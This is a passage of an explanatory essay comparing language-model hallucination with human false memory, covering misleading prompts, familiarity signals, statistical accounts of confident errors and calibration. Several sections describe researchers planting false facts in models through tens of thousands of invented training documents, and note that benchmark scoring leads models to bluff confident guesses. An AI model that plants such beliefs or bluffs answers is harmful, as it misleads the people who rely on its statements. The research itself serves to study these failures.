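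Yu and colleagues also looked for traces of the source in the models' internal activity. They scored each measure from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 1, which is perfect. The amount that activity changed when the passage changed predicted which answer the Llama model would choose, scoring 0.96. A related measure scored 0.508, about chance, at detecting whether another model, OLMo-2, had seen a text during training. The test could reliably detect only scores of about 0.57 or more, so a weak trace may exist. It seems much easier to predict which answer a model will choose than to find out where its stored knowledge came from.

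### Misleading prompts and the misinformation effect

A false passage in a prompt looks like the misleading question about the Datsun, because in both cases a correct answer is followed by a false suggestion and then a wrong answer. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions they had answered correctly without help, this time adding a paragraph that supported a wrong answer, either in the user's turn or in the model's own earlier turn.

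Five of the six models accepted the false answer more often when it came from the user. Four of the models also had versions without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, and all four of those versions were more easily misled by text in the model's own turn. Instruction tuning therefore seems to change which source a model relies on, which is more like students going along with an experimenter than like a change in memory.

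Warnings work less reliably on models than on people. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a review of human experiments from 1975 to 2025, found that warning people after they had received misinformation reduced its effect. In Han and colleagues' study, a warning in the prompt helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but made no significant difference to the four open models.

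The style of misinformation also affects how much it misleads models, though not always as the source monitoring framework predicts. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, rewrote false passages as encyclopedia entries, news reports, blogs and other kinds of text. On simple questions, formal, objective writing misled models more, as expected if models treat formality as a sign of reliability. But on questions that required combining several facts, narrative and subjective writing misled them more.

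Models may also judge a source correctly but fail to use that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates this failure from misjudging the source. It does this by attributing altered answers to real news outlets whose reliability other people have already rated.

The main difference from the human effect is that a model still has the false passage in its prompt when it answers, whereas the students in Loftus and colleagues' experiment no longer had the misleading question in front of them when they chose a slide. The passage changes the model's answer but not its weights, so the model can give its original answer again in a new conversation.

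In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of change directly. They gave a 70-billion-weight Llama model 24 false facts, such as the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one condition, they put the most convincing prompt they could find before each question. In another, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

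Both methods led the model to use the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against the false fact over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the trained model usually defended it. Training was less effective for blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity. Further training therefore resembles the lasting change that Loftus and colleagues found in people more closely than a misleading prompt does.

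Loftus and colleagues could not tell whether the false sign had replaced the original memory or was competing with it. A misleading prompt, by contrast, leaves the model's stored knowledge in place, but a prompt can be made to act more like training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents about many false facts, with each fact in a special tag at the start of the document, so that the models would treat any new fact in the tag as something they had learned. These models came close to models trained separately on each fact on some tests but fell short on others. They accepted new facts more often when the training had included more facts.

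## Missing facts and misleading familiarity

The errors discussed so far come from something the model learned, such as a rival fact or a repeated falsehood. Models also answer confidently when they have learned almost nothing about the subject. Psychologists have studied a similar mistake in people, who may assume they know something about a name because it seems familiar.

### Familiarity and recollection

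Familiarity is the sense of having encountered something before, while recollection is remembering details of the encounter. A person can be sure they have seen a face without remembering where.

Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed in 1989 that familiarity can mislead people who can't recollect its source. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, participants read a list of names and were told that nobody on it was famous. They later judged which names on a longer list belonged to famous people. Those tested right away could recollect that a name came from the first list and reject it. Those tested a day later were more likely to call a name from the first list famous than an equally obscure new name, because the old name still seemed familiar but they had forgotten why.

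People can also feel that they know an answer because parts of the question are familiar. In experiments that Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter published in 1992, people saw arithmetic problems and had to decide very quickly whether to retrieve the answer from memory or work it out. They chose retrieval more often when they had seen the numbers many times, even if a different operation made the problem new.

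### Where confident errors should peak

A model can meet a name thousands of times in its training text and a particular detail about that person only once or never. If familiarity misleads models as it misleads people, confident errors should be most common for names that the model knows well but whose details it lacks. A confident error requires the model both to answer and to be wrong, so its rate is:

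P(confident error) = P(answers) × P(wrong | answers)

Suppose a model answers 10% of questions about very obscure people and gets 95% of those answers wrong. It then makes confident errors on 9.5% of the questions. For very famous people, it might answer 98% of the questions and get 5% of those answers wrong, so it makes confident errors on 4.9%. For people in between, it might answer 80% and get half of those wrong, which raises the rate to 40%.

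This peak appears only if the model declines some questions about names it does not recognize. A model that always answers should make fewer errors as names become more popular, the same pattern we would expect if missing facts explained all the errors.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Some models have internal signals that distinguish names they can answer questions about from names they can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then compared the two groups using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals. Across all four subjects, one signal was active almost only for known names and another almost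 only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first and "Michael Joordan" the second.

The researchers also changed these signals while the chat versions of the models answered questions. When they strengthened the unknown-name signal, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the signal, it refused much less often. Strengthening the known-name signal made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The changes were about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so they show that the signals can control refusals, but not how much they do so in ordinary use.

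Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which refusing is the default. Any question activates signals that lead the model to say it lacks information. A name the model knows well, such as Michael Jordan, activates other signals that suppress this refusal. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name signals, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

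The suppression can also happen when it shouldn't. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name activated several of the known-name signals, although more weakly than Michael Jordan's did. These signals held back the refusal even though the model apparently could not recall any of Karpathy's papers, and it produced a title that suited a deep learning researcher. When the researchers strongly reduced the known-name signals, the model refused. Without any intervention, it also refused to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

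The familiarity account predicts this error, since the model answered wrongly about the better-known person and declined to answer about the other. But this is a single case, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts. Association probably also influenced the model's choice of title, because the paper is closely linked to Karpathy's field.

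### Familiarity without knowledge

An experiment has to measure familiarity and knowledge separately to show that they are separate in a model. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) does this with four models from the Polish Bielik family. Brzezinka asked each model who 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes were, and recorded its internal activity before it began to answer. Simple measures of how concentrated this activity was distinguished the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model.

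Accuracy depended much more on size. The smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger ones about 2, 10 and 19. The grading was strict, and some of the failures came from answers that had been cut off. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Even small models therefore recognized names that they could not answer reliably about, so familiarity could often be misleading.

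However, the models answered nearly every question about famous, obscure and invented athletes, refusing twice and hedging once in 2,520 responses. Familiarity cannot explain why they answered, because they also answered when a name was unfamiliar.

A follow-up by the same author, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), included Gemma-4-12B, a model that does refuse. Shifting its internal activity in the "unfamiliar" direction raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Familiarity therefore affects whether this model answers, as it appears to in Claude. Bielik seems to have a similar signal but does not tend to refuse when the signal is low.

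### Invented names and terms

The closest counterpart to the false fame experiment would test whether models claim to recognize people who are not famous. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) asked three commercial models whether they recognized 995 public figures and a set of made-up names. The models recognized between 93% and 99% of the public figures. They also claimed to recognize some of the unrelated made-up names: 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 19.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

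Familiar parts of a name do not explain these claims, because all three models claimed to recognize made-up names with a celebrity's surname less often, at 3.3%, 9.3% and 11.0%. Some of the claims may have been true, since the researchers excluded only names shared with fairly prominent people. Unlike Jacoby's participants, the models had not been shown the names beforehand, so the experiment does not test whether one earlier encounter makes a name seem famous.

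*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a closer test of Reder and Ritter's finding about the parts of a question. It recombined pieces of real terms and names into more than 62,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six open models treated these as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. The rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3.

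The models may have treated the invented terms as real because the terms were made of familiar parts. But asking what a term means also implies that it exists, and that alone could explain the higher rate. A fairer test of familiarity would ask the same question about these terms and about equally plausible ones made of rare parts.

### Error rates by popularity

Whether errors peak in the middle depends on how both refusals and accuracy change with popularity. In the follow-up study, Brzezinka sorted 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians into ten groups by Wikipedia page views and graded the models' answers about a sample of them. The largest Bielik model was right 6% of the time in the least popular group and 68% in the most popular. Its errors fell steadily as popularity rose, with no peak in the middle, as one would expect from a model that almost never refuses.

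Gemma is more informative because it sometimes refuses to answer. When it answered, it was right 0% of the time in the least popular group and 25% in the most popular. Combining these figures with its refusal rates gives confident errors on about 27% of questions about unknown names (27% answered, all wrong) and 57% of questions about well-known ones (76% answered, three quarters wrong). This calculation is rough because the refusal rates come from a different set of names. If it is approximately right, Gemma makes more confident errors about more familiar names. The expected drop in confident errors for very famous names does not appear, perhaps because Gemma had learned little about even the most popular Polish names.

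Stronger models know far more, but they still have more trouble with rare facts, often even when they have stored them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as directly recalled if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it without reasoning first.

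| Gemini-3-Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts directly recalled | **84.6%** | **63.3%** |

The difference is only 5 percentage points in storage but over 21 in recall. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the difference in recall to 12.5 points. Calderon and colleagues compare storing a fact without directly recalling it to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are confident they know something but can't immediately produce it. The original passage may have helped the model infer some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

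Wikipedia also covers fairly prominent subjects, so this result doesn't show that models have stored the birthdays of people whom few pages mention. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found some cases where the answer did seem to be missing. For obscure facts, such as the year the University of San Diego was founded, the right answer was not among the model's top 50 candidates at any layer. In the paper's examples of confident errors about well-known subjects, by contrast, the right answer was a strong candidate until the last layers suppressed it.

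None of these studies directly tests for a peak. A direct test would require a model that often declines to answer, names ranging from unknown to very famous, and separate counts of refusals and wrong answers at each level of popularity.

### Facts that appear once

Familiarity may explain why a model answers when it lacks a fact, but not why it lacks the fact or how often this should happen. The statistical account from Kalai and colleagues addresses both questions for facts that follow no pattern.

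It builds on a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear exactly once and, for simplicity, that they also make up 20% of all birthday statements. Removing one statement at random would then have a 20% chance of removing that birthday from the text entirely. The next birthday to come up should therefore also have about a 20% chance of being new to the model. Since nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, the model can only guess a new one from 365 dates and will almost always be wrong, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

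Kalai and colleagues reach the same result by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and judging whether a statement is true. The judging task uses equal numbers of true statements and random errors, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it a high enough probability. They prove that

error rate when producing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures the model's miscalibration and is usually small after initial training. If a model has learned 80% of birthdays and nothing about the rest, it will wrongly reject 20% of the true statements. True statements make up half the test, so its error rate when judging is 10%. With one right date and 364 wrong ones per person, V/E is about 0.3%. The model's rate of producing wrong birthdays should therefore be at least 19.7% minus δ.

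A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict its training text poorly, because that text rarely contains this answer. The result therefore applies to models that have had only their initial training. Later training could teach them to decline to answer.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to do this because of how developers score models. Most major benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns no marks.

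Taking points away for wrong answers changes this. If the penalty is three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

This account explains confident errors without referring to memory. It also suggests that some of these errors are poor matches for false memories, because a student who bluffs, unlike a person with a false memory, knows that they are guessing. Errors that disappear when a model is no longer rewarded for guessing are more like bluffs, and those that remain are better candidates for comparison with false memories.

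### Limited storage

Even a model that has seen every fact and may decline to answer will make errors if it lacks the room to store them all exactly. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove this for a simplified task in which the model gives each statement a score for how confident it is that the statement is on a list of known facts. The facts follow no pattern, and they are very rare among all the statements that sound plausible. The theorem says that the minimum storage per fact is

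KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits

where μ_K is the distribution of confidence scores that the model gives to facts, μ_N is the distribution it gives to non-facts, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different they are. Telling facts apart from non-facts more sharply therefore takes more storage.

In the simplest case, the model accepts every fact and a share ε of the non-facts, and the formula becomes log₂(1/ε). Accepting 1% of non-facts takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting 0.1% takes about 10. Halving the error rate takes one more bit per fact, and no finite amount of storage brings it to zero. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so a model that accepts 1% of them still accepts more than three wrong dates per person on average.

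When a model has too little room to store every fact, the best strategy under the standard training loss is to give high confidence to every fact, the same high confidence to some non-facts, and zero to the rest. Forgetting some facts or becoming unsure about all of them would result in a higher loss. The model's confidence therefore doesn't distinguish those non-facts from real facts. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in existing models that they trained further on invented ID numbers and real book numbers.

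Guo and Li argue that even in a model with billions of weights, random facts compete for space with grammar, reasoning and other patterns that do more to improve prediction. Storage is no longer the limit when a model can look up the fact in a document.

### Whether statistics make the memory analogy unnecessary

These accounts predict how many errors a model will make better than they predict which ones. In Guo and Li's theorem, all non-facts are interchangeable, so a model should be equally likely to accept any of them. People in the word-list experiments were far more selective, accepting most critical lures but almost no unrelated words. To explain this selectivity, a theory has to include similarity or association, as Nagy and colleagues' theory of gist as compression does.

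The storage theorem may still explain part of why the analogy holds. It applies to any system with limited storage that has to decide whether an item belongs to a stored set, and people make this kind of decision in a recognition test. People and models could therefore both accept false items because they face the same problem, even if their memories work differently.

It also makes a recurring wrong answer harder to interpret. If a model guesses because it lacks a fact, its answer should often change between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday did. But a model that has wrongly accepted a particular date because of limited storage could give that date every time, even without strong association, repetition or source confusion.

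If errors come only from missing facts and guessing, as in the statistical accounts, they should be most common for the rarest names. A peak at names that the model recognizes but knows little about would suggest that familiarity also matters. The evidence from Claude and Gemma makes such a peak plausible, but nobody has clearly shown one yet.

### Clinical confabulation

Some researchers prefer to call these errors confabulation, a term from neurology for false accounts that patients give without intending to deceive. Confabulation can follow damage to the frontal lobes and also occurs in Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to alcoholism. A patient who has been in the hospital for weeks may say he took a business trip yesterday, filling a gap in his memory without knowing it.

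The term fits the Karpathy example in some ways, because the model lacked the fact and answered fluently with no sign of doubt. Anthropic uses "confabulate" for such cases. But many confabulations are real memories that the patient has put in the wrong time or place, as when he says he still works at a job he retired from years ago, so "filling a gap" describes only some of them. Confabulation is also a symptom of brain damage, while models make these errors when they are working normally.

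The comparison with confabulating patients fits some models better than others. These patients seem to lack the warning that would normally make a person stop and check. Similarly, when Claude made its error about Karpathy, internal signals for a known name had suppressed its refusal. The Bielik models fit less well because their internal activity clearly distinguished invented athletes from famous ones, but they described the invented athletes anyway.

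## When confidence does not track accuracy

Missing knowledge is a bigger problem because people and models are sometimes confident in their wrong answers. People's confidence is often a good guide to whether they are right, but on some questions they are most confident when they are wrong. If model confidence is misleading for similar reasons, models should be confident in wrong answers where the training text favors a falsehood.

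### When people's confidence is informative

Calibration compares a person's average confidence with how often they are right. Resolution measures whether they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, gives the example of a person who gets 60% of questions right and is 90% sure of every right answer and 89% sure of every wrong one. This person is badly overconfident, but their confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

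A common measure of resolution is gamma. The researcher pairs each of a person's right answers with each of their wrong ones, ignores ties in confidence, and calculates

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma is (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs in which the right answer got more confidence and D is the number in which the wrong answer did. Koriat cites an earlier experiment with open-ended general-knowledge questions in which gamma averaged 0.87. At that value, the right answer gets more confidence in about 94% of pairs. *Applying confidence accuracy characteristic plots to old/new recognition memory experiments* (Tekin, DeSoto and colleagues, 2021) reports that high confidence has also meant high accuracy in all studies of adult eyewitnesses who saw an unbiased lineup.

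The correlation between confidence and accuracy can change sign within a single memory test. In *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events* (DeSoto and Roediger, 2014), people studied words from several categories and then rated their confidence on a recognition test. Confidence and accuracy were positively correlated on three different measures for studied words, but the correlation was zero or negative for unstudied words from the same categories.

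Both results make sense if confidence rises with how familiar a word seems. Suppose a list of birds includes *robin* but not *eagle*. The more familiar either word seems, the more confidently a person will say it was on the list, which is right for *robin* and wrong for *eagle*. The choice of analysis also affects the result. *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* (Roediger, Wixted and Desoto) reviews four methods of studying the relationship and concludes that it can be positive, zero or, in some circumstances, negative.

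### Confidence and the majority answer

When asked for the capital of Australia, people tend to say Sydney more often than Canberra. Koriat's *Illusions of Knowing* (1998) uses this as an example of a deceptive question, one that most people who answer get wrong. The popular answer to a question is usually the correct one, so deceptive questions can show which of the two confidence follows.

In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) had 41 students answer 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. A clear majority chose the right answer to 35 questions and the wrong answer to 13. On the 35 questions, confidence correlated with accuracy (gamma = 0.47), and the students' average confidence was within three percentage points of their accuracy. On the 13 deceptive questions, the students were more confident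 in their wrong answers than in their right ones (gamma = −0.24). They were right 23% of the time but 69% confident on average. Students who knew more showed the same reversal as those who knew less.

Koriat's conclusion that confidence follows the majority answer rather than the correct one seems slightly too strong. Among questions with similar majorities, people were more confident in the majority answer than in the other answer by 15.8 points when the majority was right, but by only 4.8 points when it was wrong. Confidence may still have tracked accuracy to some extent, unless the questions differed in some other way.

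The students did not know what the others had answered, so something in their own thinking must have corresponded to the majority answer. They reached majority answers faster and were more likely to repeat them when they retook the test. Koriat proposes that people think of several considerations when they answer, and feel more confident when these agree. People who share a culture also draw on similar considerations, so each person finds mostly consistent support for the answer that most people choose. *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) develops this idea into a general model.

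The capital of Australia shows how this could work. Suppose each thing that comes to mind has a 70% chance of favoring Sydney and a 30% chance of favoring Canberra, and a person thinks of three things and goes with the majority. About 78% of people will wrongly choose Sydney. All three things will agree for about 44% of these people, but for only about 13% of those who choose Canberra. The people who are wrong will be more confident on average because the things they think of agree more often, although everyone used the same method.

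Warnings don't necessarily help people spot misleading items. Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items*, told 20 students that most people misjudge some pairs of lines and shapes, and asked them to pick out these deceptive pairs. The students called 53% of the deceptive pairs deceptive, but also 51% of the others. Students also failed to identify deceptive general-knowledge questions unless Koriat told them the right answer. They could identify deceptive problems when the wrong answer came from quick intuition and the right one required careful reasoning. This suggests that people can't spot an error that comes from the same process as their correct answers.

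Koriat (2018) reports 16 experiments in which more confident answers were more likely to be correct on items that most people got right, but less likely to be correct on items that most people got wrong. He argues that confidence usually tracks accuracy because most people correctly answer most of the questions they meet in ordinary life.

People can feel that they know an answer even when no single wrong answer is popular. In the experiments Koriat described in 1998, about half of the deceptive questions drew four or more different wrong answers. For some deceptive questions, people who couldn't think of an answer predicted about a 90% chance of recognizing it, but recognized it only about 35% of the time. Their confidence seems to have come from how much the question brought to mind. Israeli students, for example, felt too sure that they knew which state Yale University is in, but correctly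 felt that they didn't know where the College of William and Mary is.

### Remembering, knowing and memory strength

People often say they "remember" a word that was never on the list they studied, rather than just "know" it was there. Lures, which are unstudied words that resemble the studied ones, produce more false "remember" answers when they are related in meaning and more false "know" answers when they sound similar. Some researchers have taken this as evidence of two kinds of false memory.

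*A Single Dimension of Memory Strength Underlies Semantic and Phonological False Memories* (2026) tested this with 227 students at an Australian university. The students studied both kinds of list, judged words as old or new, and then labeled their "old" answers. The results showed the same difference between the two kinds of lure, but a model with memory strength as its only dimension fitted the data almost perfectly. In this model, a person calls a word old if its strength passes one cutoff and says they "remember" it if its strength passes a higher one.

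A single dimension of strength can produce more "remember" answers for some lures and more "know" answers for others. Suppose lure strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and people answer "know" when it falls between 0.5 and 1 and "remember" when it is above 1. If lures related in meaning have an average strength of 1.5, people will "remember" 69% of them and "know" 15%. If lures that sound similar have an average strength of 0.5, people will "remember" 31% and "know" 19%. The stronger lures get fewer "know" answers because more of them pass the higher cutoff.

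Describing false memory along a single dimension makes it easier to compare with models, because a model's token probability is also a single number. If "remembering" a lure required a separate experience of recollection, it would be harder to say what a model's high confidence corresponds to. But the study covers only word lists, and a single dimension may not be enough to describe memories of richer events.

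### The prediction for models

Initial training adjusts a model's probabilities to match its training text. If one answer dominates the text, the model should therefore be confident in that answer whether or not it is true.

If a wrong answer follows a certain question 70% of the time in the training text, and the model has learned these frequencies, token probability and agreement across repeated answers will both be higher for the wrong answer than for the correct one.

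A model whose confidence in an answer matches how often that answer appears in its training text can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with one answer that accounts for 70% of the answers in the text, and that this answer is true for 70 questions and false for 30. A model that always gives the most common answer with 70% confidence will be right 70% of the time. But it will be just as confident in its 30 errors as in its correct answers, so its probabilities can't be used to identify the errors. A model can therefore be well calibrated across a benchmark and still be misleadingly confident on every question whose most common answer is false.

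The prediction for language models differs from the human results when there are many wrong answers. The wrong answers split the probability between them, as random errors did in Krestnikov's experiments, so the model should have low confidence in each, whereas people may still feel sure they know the answer.

For token probability, the prediction that confidence follows the dominant answer is close to a restatement of how training works. The experiment by Churina and colleagues supports it, since their 3-billion-parameter model strongly favored whichever answer dominated the passages. It would be more informative to find that stated confidence, or agreement across different wordings of a question, also followed dominance. A direct counterpart to Koriat's experiment would measure each answer's share of the training text, separate the questions where the most common answer is true from those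 where it is false, and calculate gamma for each group.

### Confident errors about known facts

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that missing knowledge could not explain. They asked open models each question six times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then asked these questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They counted a wrong answer as certain if the model's certainty was above the cutoff that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors met this criterion.

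*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi and colleagues, used 56 more ordinary prompts and put the range at 9% to 43%. Telling models to be accurate did not prevent such errors. When told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Given a similar instruction, Mistral-7B changed its location for the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. This looks like an error of association, since the Pacific is the ocean best known for its trenches, but the researchers did not measure associations in the training text.

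Confident errors about facts a model knows are uncommon. When given ordinary prompts, Mistral wrongly answered about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, and about 18% of those wrong answers had a high token probability. That is roughly one confident error per 100 known facts. The same calculation gives between three and four per 100 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Both figures are approximate because each combines percentages from different sets of prompts.

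The high-certainty errors were also more likely than others to recur when the prompt changed. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between a model's errors under two prompts by dividing the number that occurred under both by the number that occurred under either. For Llama on Natural Questions, the overlap was 26% for errors with high token probability and 5% for random samples of its errors. The other models showed the same pattern. One would expect this if high-certainty errors resemble false memories and many of the rest resemble guesses.

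Different models made mostly different errors. Among facts that both models in a pair knew, the overlap between their errors was only 9% to 16%. If errors came directly from dominant falsehoods in widely available text, models trained on similar text should share more of them. The comparison included low-certainty errors, which may have lowered the overlap, and the models' training texts may differ more than expected. Even so, the low overlap is a reason to doubt that dominant falsehoods alone explain errors about known facts.

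### Sorting errors by rewording

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed sorting wrong answers by whether the model can get the question right under any other wording. Their test uses paraphrases that add no hints, along with different instructions and sampling settings. It puts each question a model initially gets wrong into one of three groups:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question produces the right answer.
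- **Confabulation:** every version produces a wrong answer, and the model never expresses doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produces the right answer, but the model expresses doubt at least once.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark. "Confabulation" has a narrower meaning here than in neurology.

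The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with up to 30 paraphrases of each question. With ten paraphrases, inviting the models to answer "I don't know" reduced confabulations from 36% to 4% of the questions they got wrong, the drop described earlier. Most of those confabulations became expressions of uncertainty, which rose from 2% to 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed, rising from 62% to 64%.

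A question counts as a semantic illusion if even one paraphrase produces the right answer, which is a generous standard. For the typical question in this group, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases did so, or about four or five out of 30. Some of these right answers may have been lucky guesses, particularly where there were few plausible answers. The test can also miss knowledge, since the model might answer correctly only under a wording that the researchers did not try. Some questions moved from confabulation to semantic illusion as the researchers added paraphrases, so the share of questions in each category depends partly on how many paraphrases they used.

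Dominance could produce errors in either of the first two groups. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital but answers "Canberra" when asked where the country's parliament sits has a semantic illusion: it has stored the right answer but gives a stronger wrong one. A model trained only on the false version of a fact will answer wrongly however the question is worded, perhaps with the same confidence. Rewording the question can therefore reveal competition between answers, but it doesn't separate false memories from other errors.

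Kim and colleagues also used these groups to test methods for detecting hallucinations. They focused on seven methods that rely on uncertainty and compared their average scores for each kind of wrong answer. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the method rates the answer as more likely to be a hallucination.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
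| Score, answer-only instructions | 0.54 | 0.43 | **0.61** |
| Score, "I don't know" invited | 0.42 | 0.42 | **0.57** |
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed, "I don't know" invited | **50%** | 36% | 31% |

The methods gave their highest scores to questions on which the model had expressed doubt under at least one wording. They missed half of the confabulations that remained when the models could say "I don't know", and these are the errors a user would find hardest to notice. However, the gap of 0.07 between expressed uncertainty and confabulation in the first row is small compared with the wide differences between methods.

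The figures also show why a benchmark should count abstentions separately from wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. The first gets the remaining 40% wrong, while the second gets 10% wrong and declines to answer 30%. Their accuracy is the same, but the first makes four times as many errors. Kim and colleagues' percentages describe only questions that two small models from 2024 and 2025 had already got wrong, so they do not estimate how often the strongest models of late 2026 make errors or abstain.

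### How the measures of confidence compare

The number of confident errors depends on how researchers measure confidence. Simhi and colleagues used the probability of an answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and is low when most of the probability falls in one group. The table shows the share of errors about known facts that counted as high-certainty under each measure, for Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

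| Measure | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Natural Questions | Instruct version, TriviaQA | Instruct version, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | **42.1%** | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | **31.2%** |

For the original model, semantic entropy classed far fewer errors as certain than the other measures did. This may be because a model can be sure of its first token and still produce several different answers. For the instruction-tuned version, semantic entropy classed slightly more errors as certain than the others did, so no measure is consistently stricter. But all three found a substantial number of confident errors, so these errors are not an artifact of any one measure.

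A model's stated confidence seems to be the least useful measure for these cases. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on verbal signals were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, since a confabulated answer contains no words of doubt. Methods that read a model's internal activity did best on confabulations. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues likewise found that classifiers trained on internal activity caught more high-certainty errors than methods based on measured certainty or on prompts asking the model to reflect. The classifiers had the advantage of training on labeled errors, but the result suggests that a model's internal activity can contain signs of an error that are missing from its answers.

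### Calibration after training on human preferences

Initial training encourages calibration, because a model predicts text better when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Training on human preferences instead makes answers that people rate highly more likely, and rating a whole answer doesn't require its probability to match how often it is right. Scoring that rewards guessing can also weaken calibration.

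The closest evidence comes from comparing models before and after instruction tuning, which often includes preference training. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20% of Mistral's errors about known facts had a token probability of at least 0.5 in the original model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Llama and Gemma showed similar changes, and Simhi and colleagues note that OpenAI had already reported poorer calibration in GPT-4 after this kind of training. None of these comparisons isolates preference training from the other steps in instruction tuning.

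Tuning may damage calibration more than resolution. If it raises the probability of right and wrong answers alike, a probability of 0.9 no longer means the model is right 90% of the time, but right answers may still tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. In the table above, the share of Mistral's errors classed as certain by token probability after tuning rose on TriviaQA but fell on Natural Questions. That study's cutoff for "certain" depends on how well certainty separates right answers from wrong ones, so a general rise in probabilities would not by itself increase the share.

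## What remains after a correction

Confident errors would matter less if they were easy to correct. In studies, people often keep reasoning from a claim after accepting that it is false, but they correct the errors they were most confident in more readily than the ones they were unsure of.

### The continued influence effect

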